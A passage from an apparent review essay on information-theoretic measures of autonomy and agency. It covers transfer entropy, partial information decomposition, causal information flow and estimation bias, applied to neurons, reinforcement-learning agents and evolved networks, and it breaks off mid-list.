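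R(T) = 1 − H(firing now | own past up to T) / H(firing now)

R(T) lies between 0, when the past doesn't help predict the present, and 1, when the past predicts it perfectly. It rises with the past range T until it plateaus at the total history dependence. The timescale is the average past range, weighted by how much each range adds to R, minus the starting point of 10 milliseconds. The calculation excludes the first 10 milliseconds so that effects such as a neuron's short recovery period after firing don't dominate.

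Suppose R rises by 0.10 as the past range grows from 10 to 50 milliseconds, and by another 0.05 as it grows from 50 to 150. The midpoints of these intervals, 30 and 100 milliseconds, have an average of about 53 when weighted by the increases in R. Subtracting the initial 10 milliseconds gives a timescale of about 43 milliseconds.

R has an advantage over autocorrelation, which measures how strongly firing now resembles firing at one earlier moment. In a simple model where each active state made activity in the next step more likely, strengthening this effect lengthened the autocorrelation time, even though the process still depended directly on only one past step. The timescale derived from R stayed the same, while the total history dependence rose. In another model, a neuron adapted to its own firing over 22 seconds. Only R detected this long-range effect, because past spikes mattered more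 in combination than individually.

Rudelt and colleagues then compared 40 minutes of recording from each of four neural systems. The table gives the medians.

| Recording | Neurons | Total history dependence | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampus | 28 | 25% | 96 ms |
| Rat cortical cells in culture | 48 | 24% | 12 ms |
| Salamander retina | 111 | 11% | 23 ms |
| Mouse primary visual cortex | 142 | 8% | 37 ms |

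The hippocampus and the cultured cells depend on their past to about the same extent, but the hippocampus does so over a period eight times as long. Rudelt and colleagues cautiously suggest an explanation based on the common view that areas involved in memory and other high-level processing integrate information for longer than areas that handle early vision. They also mention that the retina is driven mainly by its input, whereas the cultured cells receive input only from one another.

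R should be interpreted cautiously because it is active information storage divided by the uncertainty about firing, so it has the same problems as storage. A neuron that merely relayed a slowly changing input would have a long timescale without integrating anything, like the reflex with the repetitive input. If a neuron behaved like the gate, it would integrate its whole past but show no history dependence. The difference between the hippocampus and the retina is therefore a reason to look for a difference in integration, but researchers would have to record or control what the neurons receive to find one.

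### Integrated information over longer spans

Integrated information theory calculates the effects of a system's present state one step ahead. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* extends the calculation to any number of steps, τ, with noise replacing the signals across the cut at every step.

In the swap from the earlier discussion of integration, bits A and B exchange values at every step. If noise replaces what A sends to B, one of the two bits is lost after one step. After two steps, the noise has passed through B and back to A, so both bits are lost. The smallest loss therefore rises from 1 bit to 2, although the swap never combines two inputs. The increase reflects how the parts are connected, since the longer span gives the noise time to spread from one to the other.

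Something similar happens in the published model, which has infinitely many on/off units that all influence one another. In a version with a single region of units, integrated information appeared to grow without limit as τ increased when the coupling strength was close to the level at which the units begin to settle into a common state. The paper acknowledges that a larger τ can raise integrated information simply because the cut lasts longer.

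When the model included an agent and an environment, the paper reported values only for an infinite time span τ. Which unit was more integrated then depended on the strength of the coupling. In the simpler of two versions, it was the agent alone near the critical point at a coupling of 0.8, and the agent and environment together at 1.2. Because τ was the same throughout, these results can't show whether the agent alone would be more integrated over short spans and the agent and environment together over long ones, or the reverse. Comparing several finite values of τ in the same model could test this.

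### Limited data and shuffled series

So far the transfer entropies of the coin-driven devices have been exact, because their rules fix all the probabilities. With recorded data, the simplest approach is to count how often each combination of states occurs and use the frequencies as probabilities. This "plug-in" estimate is usually too high when data are limited, because chance patterns in the data raise it.

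Two unrelated series of fair coin tosses have a true transfer entropy of zero. With 10,000 samples and k = l = 5, the target has 32 possible histories, each of which occurs about 312 times, so the next toss is close to evenly split after each one. Adding the source's history makes 1,024 combinations, each of which occurs only about ten times. Ten fair tosses often split 7 to 3 or 6 to 4, and this unevenness shows up in the estimate as predictive information from the source.

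For binary series with N samples, the leading term of the bias in bits is

(2ˡ − 1) × 2ᵏ / (2N ln 2)

With k = l = 5, the numerator is 31 × 32 = 992, and the bias is 992 / (2 × 10,000 × ln 2), or about 0.07 bits. With k = l = 3, the bias is only 0.004 bits. With k = l = 7, the formula gives more than 1 bit, which is impossible for a binary target, so the approximation no longer holds.

This bias seriously distorts the proposed span of integration. With k fixed at 1, it is about 0.0001 bits at l = 1 and 0.04 bits at l = 8, and it roughly doubles with every further step. Someone who lengthened l until the estimate stopped rising could reach a large l and conclude that a system with no input was integrating information over a long period. Bryant and colleagues warn that short brain-imaging series with few measurements per second may not be long enough for these methods.

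Shuffled copies of the data, called surrogates, show how large the bias is. The researcher keeps each next state of the target paired with the target's own history but pairs it with a source history from another moment. This removes any real dependence on the source while keeping the number of samples and possible histories the same. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a range of values that chance alone could produce. If the original series give 0.09 bits and the surrogates average 0.07, the corrected estimate is 0.02 bits. The share of surrogates that reach 0.09 shows how easily chance could have produced the original result.

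The right way to shuffle depends on the data. Wibral and colleagues exchanged whole stretches of the source recording, which preserves the order of events within each stretch. Rudelt and colleagues shuffled a neuron's past and subtracted the resulting bias. This tends to subtract too much, so the corrected value is a cautious lower limit. In a model neuron, the correction also led them to underestimate the timescale. Estimates of the timescale also depend on the length of the recording. From three minutes of simulated data, their method recovered about 95% of the total history dependence but only about 75% of the timescale, because the contributions from the distant past are small and hard to detect.

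Surrogates can't correct a poor choice of k. For the two clocks that repeat 0, 0, 1, 1 one step apart, the transfer entropy with k = 1 is 1 bit and almost every shuffled copy would score close to zero. The result would look highly significant, although the clocks are unconnected. Wollstadt found that choosing such settings by rule of thumb can make transfer entropy estimates too high or too low, or leave transfer entropy undetected.

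Surrogates also can't supply information that the recording doesn't contain. Ten thousand samples are plenty for finding a 20-step delay line, because the researcher can test one lag at a time. But if a device outputs the parity of the last 20 tosses, its dependence on them can't be detected unless the analysis includes all 20. Those tosses have more than a million possible combinations, and the recording would contain fewer than one in a hundred of them.

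## Whether the measures show that behaviour depends on context

Transfer entropy is 1 bit for both the reflex and the gate, although only the gate's response to the coin depends on its own state. The gate is a very simple case of context dependence, in which the same input leads to different behaviour depending on a system's internal state or its other inputs. A more familiar case is a cat that chases a mouse when hungry and ignores it when full.

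The two systems have the same transfer entropy because it measures only the information the coin adds for an observer who already knows the system's state. An observer who did not know the state would learn a full bit about the reflex from the coin but nothing about the gate, and transfer entropy does not capture this difference.

### Splitting the information into four parts

In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition, which takes both observers into account. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Here the target is the system's next state, S′, and the sources are its present state, S, and the environment, E:

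- Uₑ is unique information from the environment, which S does not give.
- Uₛ is unique information from the system's state, which E does not give.
- R is shared information, which either source gives.
- C is synergistic information, which only the two together give.

An observer who knows both sources has all four parts. An observer who knows one source has its unique part and the shared part:

I(S′;S,E) = Uₛ + Uₑ + R + C

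I(S′;S) = Uₛ + R

I(S′;E) = Uₑ + R

Transfer entropy is what E adds for someone who knows S, so it is the first line minus the second:

T(E→S) = I(S′;S,E) − I(S′;S) = Uₑ + C

Conditioning on the state therefore removes the shared information, as Schreiber intended, but it also brings in the synergistic information.

The reflex's state gives no information about its next state, so Uₛ and R are both zero, provided that no part can be negative. The coin alone gives 1 bit, which must be Uₑ, and nothing remains for C. Neither source alone gives any information about the gate's next state, so the first three parts are zero and C is 1 bit. The same reasoning covers the two clocks:

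| System | Uₑ | Uₛ | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock in an environment that alternates in step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ingel and colleagues rewrite the autonomy measures in the same way. Conditional autonomy is Uₛ + C, self-prediction is Uₛ + R, and non-trivial closure is R − C. The gate gets the maximum score on both transfer entropy and conditional autonomy because both include C.

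### State-independent and state-dependent transfer

In *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, Williams and Beer (2011) call the two parts of transfer entropy state-independent transfer (Uₑ) and state-dependent transfer (C). One of their examples gradually changes the reflex into the gate. When the system is at 0, it always copies the coin. When it is at 1, it copies the coin with probability 1 − d and takes the opposite value with probability d.

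| d | Transfer entropy | State-independent | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reflex) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1 (gate) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Transfer entropy is the same at 0.25 and 0.75, but it is mostly state-independent at 0.25 and almost entirely state-dependent at 0.75.

Williams and Beer connect the distinction with control theory. An open-loop controller acts on a system without checking its state, while a closed-loop controller checks first. Open-loop control is enough to put the reflex at 1, since the controller only has to set the coin to 1, but putting the gate at 1 takes closed-loop control, since the controller has to check the gate before choosing an input. Williams and Beer prove that open-loop control can be perfect exactly when state-independent transfer is enough for perfect control. State-dependent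 transfer is thus a sign that outsiders can't control a system without checking its state, which is at least one thing people expect of an agent.

They also reanalysed the recording of the patient with sleep apnea. State-independent transfer between heart rate and breathing was consistent with zero in both directions, so on this analysis the transfer entropy was all state-dependent, and the lagged mutual information that Schreiber had compared with it was all shared information. Heart rate gave the most information about breathing when the patient's chest volume was low, less when it was high, and very little when it was near its average.

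That variation is good evidence that some of the transfer depended on the state of the breathing. The claim that all of it did is weaker, because it relies on Williams and Beer's way of calculating shared information, which later critics think gives values that are too high. If so, the estimate of unique information is too low and that of synergy too high.

### The objection that transfer entropy credits the wrong source

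James and colleagues reserve the term "information flow" for information in a target that one can attribute to the source's past alone. The gate's bit does not qualify, because an observer who learns the coin and the gate's state one after the other will attribute the bit to whichever they learn second. Transfer entropy always takes the state first and so attributes the bit to the coin. James and colleagues therefore conclude that it overestimates flow.

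Transfer entropy can also miss an influence completely. In one example, a third series shows 1 whenever the previous tosses of two independent coins differed. The transfer entropy from each coin to the third series is zero, so a network with an arrow for every positive transfer entropy would be three unconnected points. Conditioning on the other coin raises each value to 1 bit, but the two values then add up to 2 bits, although the third series contains only 1 bit per step.

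James and colleagues add that directed information has the same flaw because it is a sum of transfer entropies. Abel and colleagues' measure of plasticity is based on directed information, so it can't distinguish the reflex from the gate either.

The decomposition corrects the error with the gate because it separates out the synergistic bit and assigns it to neither source. James and colleagues suggest that unique information could serve as a measure of flow if someone found an accurate way to measure it. For studying context dependence, though, the synergy is what matters. Transfer entropy is sensitive to the gate only because it includes this synergy, which also makes it a poor measure of flow.

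In the example with two coins, if a researcher treats both coins as a single environment, that environment determines the third series whatever the series' own state. The whole bit then counts as state-independent, although the response to each coin depends on the other. Williams and Beer deal with this by also splitting the transfer from several sources into unique, shared and synergistic parts, which makes this bit synergistic. But the researcher has to suspect beforehand that one input is the context for another and record them separately.

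### The lack of an agreed calculation

The decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations. For the one-bit systems, so many of the known quantities are zero that the equations determine all four parts. Most systems also require a definition of one of the parts, usually shared information.

Williams and Beer's definition of redundant information takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each possible value of the target, then averages over those values. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, object that two sources can give the same amount of information without giving the same information.

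One of their examples, at its extreme setting, combines the reflex with a memory cell that never changes into one two-bit system. The system's present state determines the cell's next state, and the coin determines the reflex's next state, so each gives 1 bit about the system's next state. Williams and Beer's definition counts these as the same bit, which makes all the transfer from the coin state-dependent. Harder and colleagues also check whether the two sources change the forecast in the same direction. They find no shared information, so all the transfer is state-independent. Their answer is better here because the reflex ignores the cell. The disagreement matters because the combined system and the gate both have 1 bit of transfer entropy and 1 bit of conditional autonomy, and only the decomposition could distinguish them.

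The two definitions give the same answer for the cat that chases a mouse only when it is hungry, but other researchers would dispute that answer. Suppose the cat is hungry half the time and a mouse is present half the time, independently. If we already know whether the cat is hungry, learning whether a mouse is present gives 0.5 bits about whether the cat will chase. Both definitions count all 0.5 bits as synergy, and a further 0.31 bits as information shared between hunger and the mouse's presence. The argument for counting information as shared is that a full cat and an absent mouse each rule out a chase, so learning either fact changes the forecast in partly the same way.

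Others have argued that independent sources can't share information about anything. On that view, 0.31 of the 0.5 bits are unique to the mouse and only 0.19 are synergistic, so the state-dependent share of the transfer is 38% instead of 100% for what is probably the most ordinary kind of context dependence.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best. Part of the reason is that no definition can have all the properties people want. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove this for three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

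- It is never negative.
- It obeys a chain rule. The information about a two-part target equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part once the first is known.
- It does not change when one relabels the outcomes, for example by writing A, B, C and D for 00, 01, 10 and 11.

A decomposition has to give up at least one of these properties, so a cleverer definition is unlikely to end the dispute. Researchers will have to decide which property they can do without.

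With three sources, the parts of a decomposition may also no longer determine the total information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems with the same parts but different totals. An internal state and two separate inputs already make three sources. *Modes of Information Flow* avoids the problem by splitting transfer entropy into two kinds of flow without requiring them to fit into a complete decomposition, partly because such a decomposition may not exist.

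Researchers still use the method. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) proposes using it to distinguish brain areas that compare their input with a prediction from areas that only relay predictable information. A sensible precaution is to use more than one definition and rely only on results that hold for all of them.

### Agents that look for food and repeat patterns

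Ingel and colleagues took that precaution and got similar results from two definitions. They applied the decomposition to reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, and tracked the four parts during training.

The first task used a grid of 5 by 5 squares, with food that appeared in one of the corners. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for every move. At each step before the agent arrived, the food had a fixed chance of vanishing. When that chance was 4%, the best policy was to go after the food every time. When it was 10%, the best policy was to go only if the food was close. E was the food's location, or its absence. S was the set of corners the agent was heading for. The researchers used this set because the agent's position on the grid had given results that were hard to interpret.

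Shared information and non-trivial closure both rose as the agent learned. They were almost equal, so synergy must have been small. The agent's unique information ended at zero in the 4% version, where its destination simply followed the food. The paper is inconsistent about the autonomy measures. According to its results section, they fell because the best policies leave less freedom, but according to its discussion, they rose through most of training and fell at the end. Starting the agent and the food in random states changed the values considerably during the first half of training.

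The rise in shared information is expected, because an agent that has learned to head for the food has a destination that matches the food's location. With S defined this way, the measure comes close to simply measuring the agent's success. Ingel and colleagues also prefer to call the shared information coherence between agent and environment, rather than a sign that the agent had internalised its environment.

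In the second task, the agent had to reproduce the pattern 2, 1, 1 repeatedly. On each pass the whole pattern was either visible or hidden, and when it was hidden the agent observed only zeros. The agent gained 1 point for a correct symbol and lost 0.9 for a wrong one. It was a neural network with a memory, and S was the state of that memory, sorted into 15 bins. Ingel and colleagues trained 30 networks at each of 11 probabilities of hiding the pattern, from 0 to 1. Every 100 training steps, they paused training and recorded 600 steps of behaviour.

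In one network studied in detail, the pattern was hidden 90% of the time. The success rate began at about two thirds, which an agent can achieve by always answering 1, then rose to almost 100%, and shared information rose with it. Across all the networks, shared information and success correlated more strongly the more often the pattern was hidden.

Unique information from the memory made up almost all of conditional autonomy at the end of training. Conditional autonomy was a small part of the total information about the memory's next state when the pattern was hidden no more than half the time, and the larger part when the pattern was hidden more often. Both quantities fell in bits as the pattern was hidden more often, but the total fell faster, so conditional autonomy became a larger proportion of it.

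Ingel and colleagues then disturbed the agents' input by giving each symbol a 20% chance of being wrong whenever the pattern was visible. Networks with more unique information from memory in the undisturbed task tended to do better in the disturbed one, again most clearly when the pattern was often hidden. This is the study's most useful result, because a measurement made under normal conditions helped predict how an agent would cope with unreliable input.

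A second disturbance replaced the pattern with 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and produced the old one when they could not. None of the four parts had an interesting relation to success.

These agents' behaviour depended on context. To succeed with a hidden pattern, an agent had to answer the same observation, 0, with 2 at one point in the cycle and with 1 at the next two. Yet synergy stayed close to zero, probably because of the choice of variables. E was the true state of the environment, which included the current place in the pattern even when the agent could not see it. The target was the memory's next state, not the agent's action. Someone who knows the true place in the pattern has little need to combine it with the memory's current contents to predict the memory's next state. A more direct test would measure how the observation and the memory together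 determine the action.

This is an early result from two small tasks. The links with reward and robustness are correlations, and the estimates for the pattern task came from raw frequencies. The 15 present memory states, 15 next memory states and 6 environment states give 1,350 possible combinations, more than the 600 recorded steps. A trained network probably visits few of them, but the estimates are still likely to be somewhat too high.

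### A larger test of synergy inside agents

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied reinforcement-learning agents on six tasks, from balancing a pole to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used two kinds of network and two learning algorithms per task, with ten runs of each combination. Their measure, causal emergence, is the information that a whole network layer gives about its future beyond what its parts give. They computed it for 64 units in each agent.

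Pigozzi and Levin found that causal emergence in the first fifth of training predicted the final reward better than any one of five standard measures, such as entropy, on all six tasks. It did worse than the five measures combined on four tasks, equally well on one and better on one. Adding it to the combined measures improved the prediction on three of the six tasks, so on those tasks it seems to contain some information that the standard measures miss.

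The study does not show whether synergy reflects context dependence. It measures synergy among the units of a network, not between the network's state and its input, and Pigozzi and Levin leave the interaction with the environment for later work. One of their two kinds of network has no memory, so its present activity can affect its later activity only through the agent's actions and its next observations. Their calculation also assumes that the units' activities are jointly Gaussian, so, like Seth's linear measure of autonomy, it would miss a unit that behaved like the gate.

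*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to large language models. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that the word "integration" conflates parts that carry the same information with parts that complement each other. Only the second could reflect the kind of context dependence seen in the gate.

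### Whether synergy is context dependence

A staircase light with a switch at each end of the stairs is an XOR circuit, because flipping either switch turns the light on or off depending on the position of the other. If people set the two switches independently and at random, the switches give 1 bit of synergistic information about the light, the maximum for anything with two states, but few people would say that the light takes account of its context as a cat does.

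The light does seem to depend on context, but it has very few contexts. Synergy does not measure the number of contexts. Eight staircase lights in eight separate houses together have 8 bits of synergy, although each light still has only two contexts.

Synergy can also be high where the effect of an input does not vary. Harder and colleagues describe a system that copies a coin with some probability and otherwise keeps its present state. If the probability is 0.4, the transfer entropy is 0.24 bits, and all of it is state-dependent under both their definition and Williams and Beer's. But a coin that shows 1 instead of 0 raises the chance that the next state is 1 by 40 percentage points, whatever the present state is. Under these definitions, the coin provides no unique information because the present state predicts the next state better than the coin does, so all the information the coin provides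 by itself counts as shared. Harder and colleagues find this result surprising.

The opposite error occurs when the context that matters is rare. Suppose a device copies a fair coin, but does the opposite when an internal alarm is on, which happens at random in 1% of steps. The alarm completely reverses the device's response to the coin, but only 0.08 bits of the transfer entropy from coin to device are state-dependent, and the other 0.92 bits are state-independent. An animal's rarest states, such as being injured or cornered, may be the ones in which a different response matters most, but an average over time gives them almost no weight.

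Like the other information measures, synergy does not measure whether a response benefits the animal. A cat that pounced on mice when full, pounced on empty grass when hungry, and otherwise sat still would follow the XOR rule. This cat would starve, but it would score 1 bit, whereas the cat that hunts sensibly scores at most 0.5 bits.

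## Whether observed information flow is enough or interventions are needed

Most of the measures discussed so far are observational, meaning that researchers calculate them from what a system happens to do in its current environment. The result can therefore change when the environment changes, even if the system stays the same.

### The reflex in an alternating world

The reflex always copies the present state of its environment. When the environment is a fair coin tossed at every step, transfer entropy is 1 bit and self-prediction, A*, is 0. Suppose instead that the environment alternates between 0 and 1, with a single fair coin toss deciding which value comes first. After the first step, the reflex holds the environment's previous value, which is the opposite of the environment's present value. If the reflex is at 0, the environment is at 1, so the reflex will go to 1 next. The reflex's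 current state alone is therefore enough to predict its next state, so transfer entropy falls to 0 and self-prediction rises to 1 bit.

By these numbers, the reflex used to depend entirely on its surroundings and now determines itself, although nobody has altered it. A clock that alternates on its own, starting from the value opposite to the environment's, would produce exactly the same record. In this world, a researcher cannot distinguish the reflex from the clock with any observational measure, however much data they collect.

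The two devices would behave differently only if the system and the environment had the same value. If both were at 0, the reflex would stay at 0 and the clock would go to 1. This never happens in the alternating world, but an experimenter can make it happen by setting the environment with a coin toss at every step. The reflex then follows the coin and its transfer entropy is 1 bit again, while the clock keeps alternating and its transfer entropy is 0. Biologists do something similar with daily rhythms. A mouse that wakes every evening may be following the light or an internal clock, and they can find out which by keeping it in constant darkness.

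### Causal information flow

In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) turned this kind of experiment into a measure. They compare it to adding dye to a river to find out where the water goes. One could inject noise into a system and see where it turns up, but a small disturbance is a poor guide to the flow in an undisturbed system because information, unlike water, is not additive, as the gate's synergistic bit shows.

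Ay and Polani instead use the probabilities that would hold if someone set the variables from outside. For the flow from environment to system, their definition reads:

flow(E→S′) = Σ p(s) p(e | do s) p(s′ | do e, do s) log₂ [ p(s′ | do e, do s) / Σ p(e* | do s) p(s′ | do e*, do s) ]

The word "do" marks a value that an experimenter has set, and the sum inside the brackets runs over all possible values e* of the environment. The fraction compares the forecast of s′ after setting the environment to e with the average forecast over all settings. If setting the environment makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and the flow is zero.

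In the alternating world, the random start makes both values of E equally likely. If someone sets E to 1, the reflex is certain to go to 1. The average forecast gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the flow is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. For the clock, the two forecasts are the same, so the flow is zero.

| System and world | T(E→S) | A0 | A* | Causal information flow from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex, coin tosses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
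| Reflex, alternating world | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock, alternating world | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a very similar example from Ay and Polani, two units that start from different values and copy each other produce the same sequence as two unconnected units that each invert themselves. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases, but causal information flow is 1 bit for the units that copy each other.

In another of their examples, a source sends the same random bit to two units, X and Y, so they always agree. In one version, a third unit copies X. In the other, it copies X if X and Y agree and picks a value at random if they disagree. Since X and Y never disagree, recordings of the two versions are identical. When someone sets Y, the information flow from X to the third unit is 1 bit in the first version and about 0.31 bits in the second. This difference depends entirely on what the third unit would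 do if X and Y disagreed, which never happens in the recordings.

Causal information flow also depends on the environment as well as the system, because it weights each value of the environment, E, by how often it occurs. If E is 1 nine times out of ten, independently of the reflex's state, the flow into the reflex is only 0.47 bits, and if E never changes, the flow is zero. A researcher could instead weight every value equally. The reflex would then score 1 bit in any environment, but rare or impossible inputs would count as much as ordinary ones.

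Intervention also does not help with context dependence. When the environment is a fair coin, causal information flow is 1 bit for both the reflex and the gate, the same as transfer entropy.

### Information transfer and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that transfer entropy measures how much knowing the source helps to predict the target, whereas a measure of causal effect captures how much changing the source would alter the target. Because the two have different uses, a failure to measure causal influence would not by itself be a reason to replace transfer entropy.

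The measures were compared in a row of cells, each either on or off. Rule 54 determines a cell's next state from its own present state and those of its two neighbours. Most of the row settles into a background pattern that repeats every four steps, and patterns called gliders travel across it.

The background is like the alternating world on a larger scale. With 16 steps of history, a cell's own past is almost enough to predict its next state, so transfer entropy from its neighbour is close to zero. But changing the neighbour would change the cell, and causal information flow is about as strong in the background as in the gliders. Transfer entropy is high in the gliders, in the direction they travel. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct. The same rule applies to every cell, so there is no reason for the direct causal effect to be stronger in a glider, but a cell's past alone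 does not predict a glider's arrival.

They also give average values for the whole row, measured from each cell to its right-hand neighbour:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, 16 steps of history | 0.080 |
| Transfer entropy, 16 steps of history, also conditioning on the other neighbour | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, 1 step of history, also conditioning on the other neighbour | 0.521 |
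| Causal information flow | 0.523 |

Transfer entropy comes very close to causal information flow when it uses a short history. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore recommend this version as the next best measure when intervention is impossible. The analyst must condition on all the other direct causes and include in the target's history only the past states that directly affect its next state.

This advice can't settle the case of the alternating world, because choosing the history length requires already knowing whether the device is a reflex or a clock. The reflex's own past has no effect on its next state, so the right length is zero, which gives 1 bit. The clock's last state does affect its next state, so the right length is one step, which gives 0.

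Statistical methods can sometimes recover the effect of an intervention from observations, but they need recordings of all the relevant combinations of states, and two of the four combinations never occur in the alternating world. Lizier and Prokopenko use the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only if there is flammable material nearby. Transfer entropy can't reveal the connection unless someone has observed the short circuit with flammable material nearby and no other possible cause of fire.

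Transfer entropy can also be positive where influence is impossible. Under rule 54, a cell can't affect another cell two places away in a single step. Lizier and Prokopenko still found substantial transfer entropy over that distance, because the distant cell's state correlates with that of the cell in between. The transfer entropy disappeared once they conditioned on the cells in between. They recommend establishing the causes first, then using transfer entropy to study how a system processes information.

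For agency, the causal question seems to come first, because the requirement that an agent be the source of its own actions is a claim about causes. Observational measures can support that claim only with further assumptions.

### Albantakis's comparison of evolved agents

The alternating world is artificial, so the choice between observing and intervening may not matter in less contrived systems. Albantakis compared observational and interventional measures in simulated agents whose wiring she knew completely.

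Each agent was a small network of on/off units with up to four hidden units between its sensors and motors. Evolution determined the connections between units and each unit's rule. The agents had to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. They earned points for each location they visited on the path and for finishing early, and lost a quarter of a point for every step off it. Albantakis ran 50 evolutions in each of three conditions and took one agent from the final generation of each evolution.

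| Condition | Turn symbols | Meaning of the symbols | Generations | Agents that completed every path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No associative memory needed | 2 | Always the same | 50,000 | 50 of 50 |
| Two-symbol memory | 2 | Changed at random between trials | 150,000 | 31 of 50 |
| Four-symbol memory | 4 | Changed at random between trials | 150,000 | 16 of 50 |

In the memory conditions, an agent could do well by finding out what the symbols meant in the current trial and remembering it. Albantakis analysed the 97 agents that completed every path. Their networks still differed, and only some had feedback between hidden units.

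Her observational measure was conditional autonomy over four steps of input, with the agent's sensors used in place of the environment. Because the networks contained no randomness, this equals the uncertainty about the hidden and motor units that remains when the last four sensor states are known. It was close to 0 bits when the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit in both memory conditions, and it hardly varied within each condition. In the two-symbol condition, the extra bit probably represents which symbol means left in the current trial, which the agent has to remember.

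For the interventional version, Albantakis used the agents' responses when every possible state was equally likely. The values were again higher in the memory conditions, but now they varied considerably among agents in the same condition. The correlation between the two versions was 0.70, which may overstate their similarity, because both were higher in the memory conditions and that alone would produce a positive correlation.

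The observational measure therefore seems to have measured mainly the task, since an agent's score could have been guessed from its condition alone. The interventional measure detected differences in how the agents were built. Observation and intervention differed even more sharply on dynamic complexity, meaning how varied the patterns of activity were. When Albantakis set the agents' networks to every possible starting state and held their inputs fixed, the two-symbol agents had the most complex activity. In recordings of normal behaviour, the order of the three conditions was reversed.

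The interventional measure is not necessarily better for agency. One sensor indicated that the agent was on the path and another that it was off the path, so the two should never be on together. If every sensor state is equally likely, both are on a quarter of the time. Evolution would not have favored one response to this combination over another, so some of the variation among agents may come from reactions to impossible situations. Albantakis did not separate this from variation that could matter to the agents.

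Albantakis also traced the direct causes of each agent's motor states and calculated what share of them lay in the hidden units rather than the sensors. This share varied widely in all three conditions and did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. One agent from the condition without associative memory had low interventional autonomy and a Φ of zero, yet its hidden units made up a large share of the causes of its actions. So how far a system determines its own internal states appears to be a separate question from how far those states determine its actions. The second question is closer to most people's idea of agency, and Albantakis classifies the share as a measure of agency.

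However, the share covers only causes one step back. A hidden unit that merely passed a sensor's state on to a motor would count as an internal cause, even though the input had already determined what the motor would do. Causes can be traced further back, which would help to distinguish relaying an input from making a decision.

The sensors' information about the motors one step later was lowest in the two-symbol memory condition. Albantakis expected memory to reduce it, because an agent that uses its memory relies less on its present input. The value was not as low for the four-symbol agents, perhaps because they solved the task in other ways. None used both of the sensors that distinguished the four symbols, and two ignored the symbols.

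There is also a dispute about whether the extra bit in the memory conditions should count as autonomy. The agent learned the meaning of the symbols from its environment, so the bit might disappear if one conditioned on enough past inputs. Conditioning on still more of them could leave only random noise to count as autonomy. Albantakis concludes that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and that a measure of autonomy should not discount it altogether. I find this convincing, since otherwise learning from experience could never make an animal more autonomous.

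### Agency gain

*From Prediction to Self* combines an observational measure with an intervention meant to check it. In its simulated world, four signals rise and fall in waves with some noise, and a small neural network can push one of them up or down. Two predictors forecast the next values from the network's internal state, but only one of them also receives the network's action. Agency gain is the difference between their errors:

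agency gain = squared error without the action − squared error with the action

A positive gain alone did not show much, because knowing the actions removed 98.8% of the prediction error when they were random and 80.7% after the network had learned to choose them.

The paper therefore adds a "spike test", which gives the predictor zero in place of the action value while the real action continues to affect the signal, then divides the predictor's new error by its old one. The ratio was 17.3 for the trained network and 0.95 for the untrained one. The paper takes this as evidence that only the trained network had a functioning causal loop, but it also gives a simpler explanation. The untrained network's predictor had already learned to use the action, but the network's actions were close to zero during the test, so replacing them with zero changed almost nothing.

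The test can fail in the other direction too. With one training method, the network settled on a constant action. Knowing this action hardly improved the forecasts, yet the spike ratio averaged about 140 because the predictor had come to depend on receiving that value. According to the paper, the test is not informative in such cases.

A more basic limitation is that the spike test intervenes on the predictor and not on the world. For example, a weather station might raise a flag whenever its barometer falls, and a predictor might receive the flag's position but not the barometer reading. Disconnecting the flag would make the predictor's rain forecasts worse, even though flags do not cause rain. In the experiment, the action did affect the signal because the simulation was built that way, but the test alone could not have shown this.

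A separate experiment did switch the action off. Over 2,000 steps, the network that had chosen its own actions recovered to 74.8% of its usual accuracy. A control network, whose actions had been random noise with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation, recovered to only 57.2%. Matching the noise makes it less likely that the control did worse simply because it had to adjust to a different kind of signal.

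In another comparison, the researcher trained both kinds of network to represent whether they were acting, then removed the training signal. The network with the causal loop was still correct 94.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the control and 50% for chance. Most of the paper's results come from a single random seed, so they need replication.

Agency gain also depends on actions varying. Someone who leans steadily against a door to keep it shut has no agency gain, because the constant push adds nothing to the forecast. Removing the person would immediately show their influence. When the researcher trained the network directly to increase agency gain, its action became constant and the gain vanished.

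### Grading adaptation by responses to interventions

One can also change how the world responds to an action and see whether the system changes its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose this in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. Their example is Mr Jones, who turns on a sprinkler because it makes his grass green. If someone replaced the grass with a kind that needs less water, he would presumably water it less, which would show that his behaviour depends on what the sprinkler achieves.

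MacDermott and colleagues suggest grading this kind of adaptation in several ways:

- how quickly the system adapts;
- how well it performs with the change compared with how well it performs without it;
- which changes in its environment it can adapt to;
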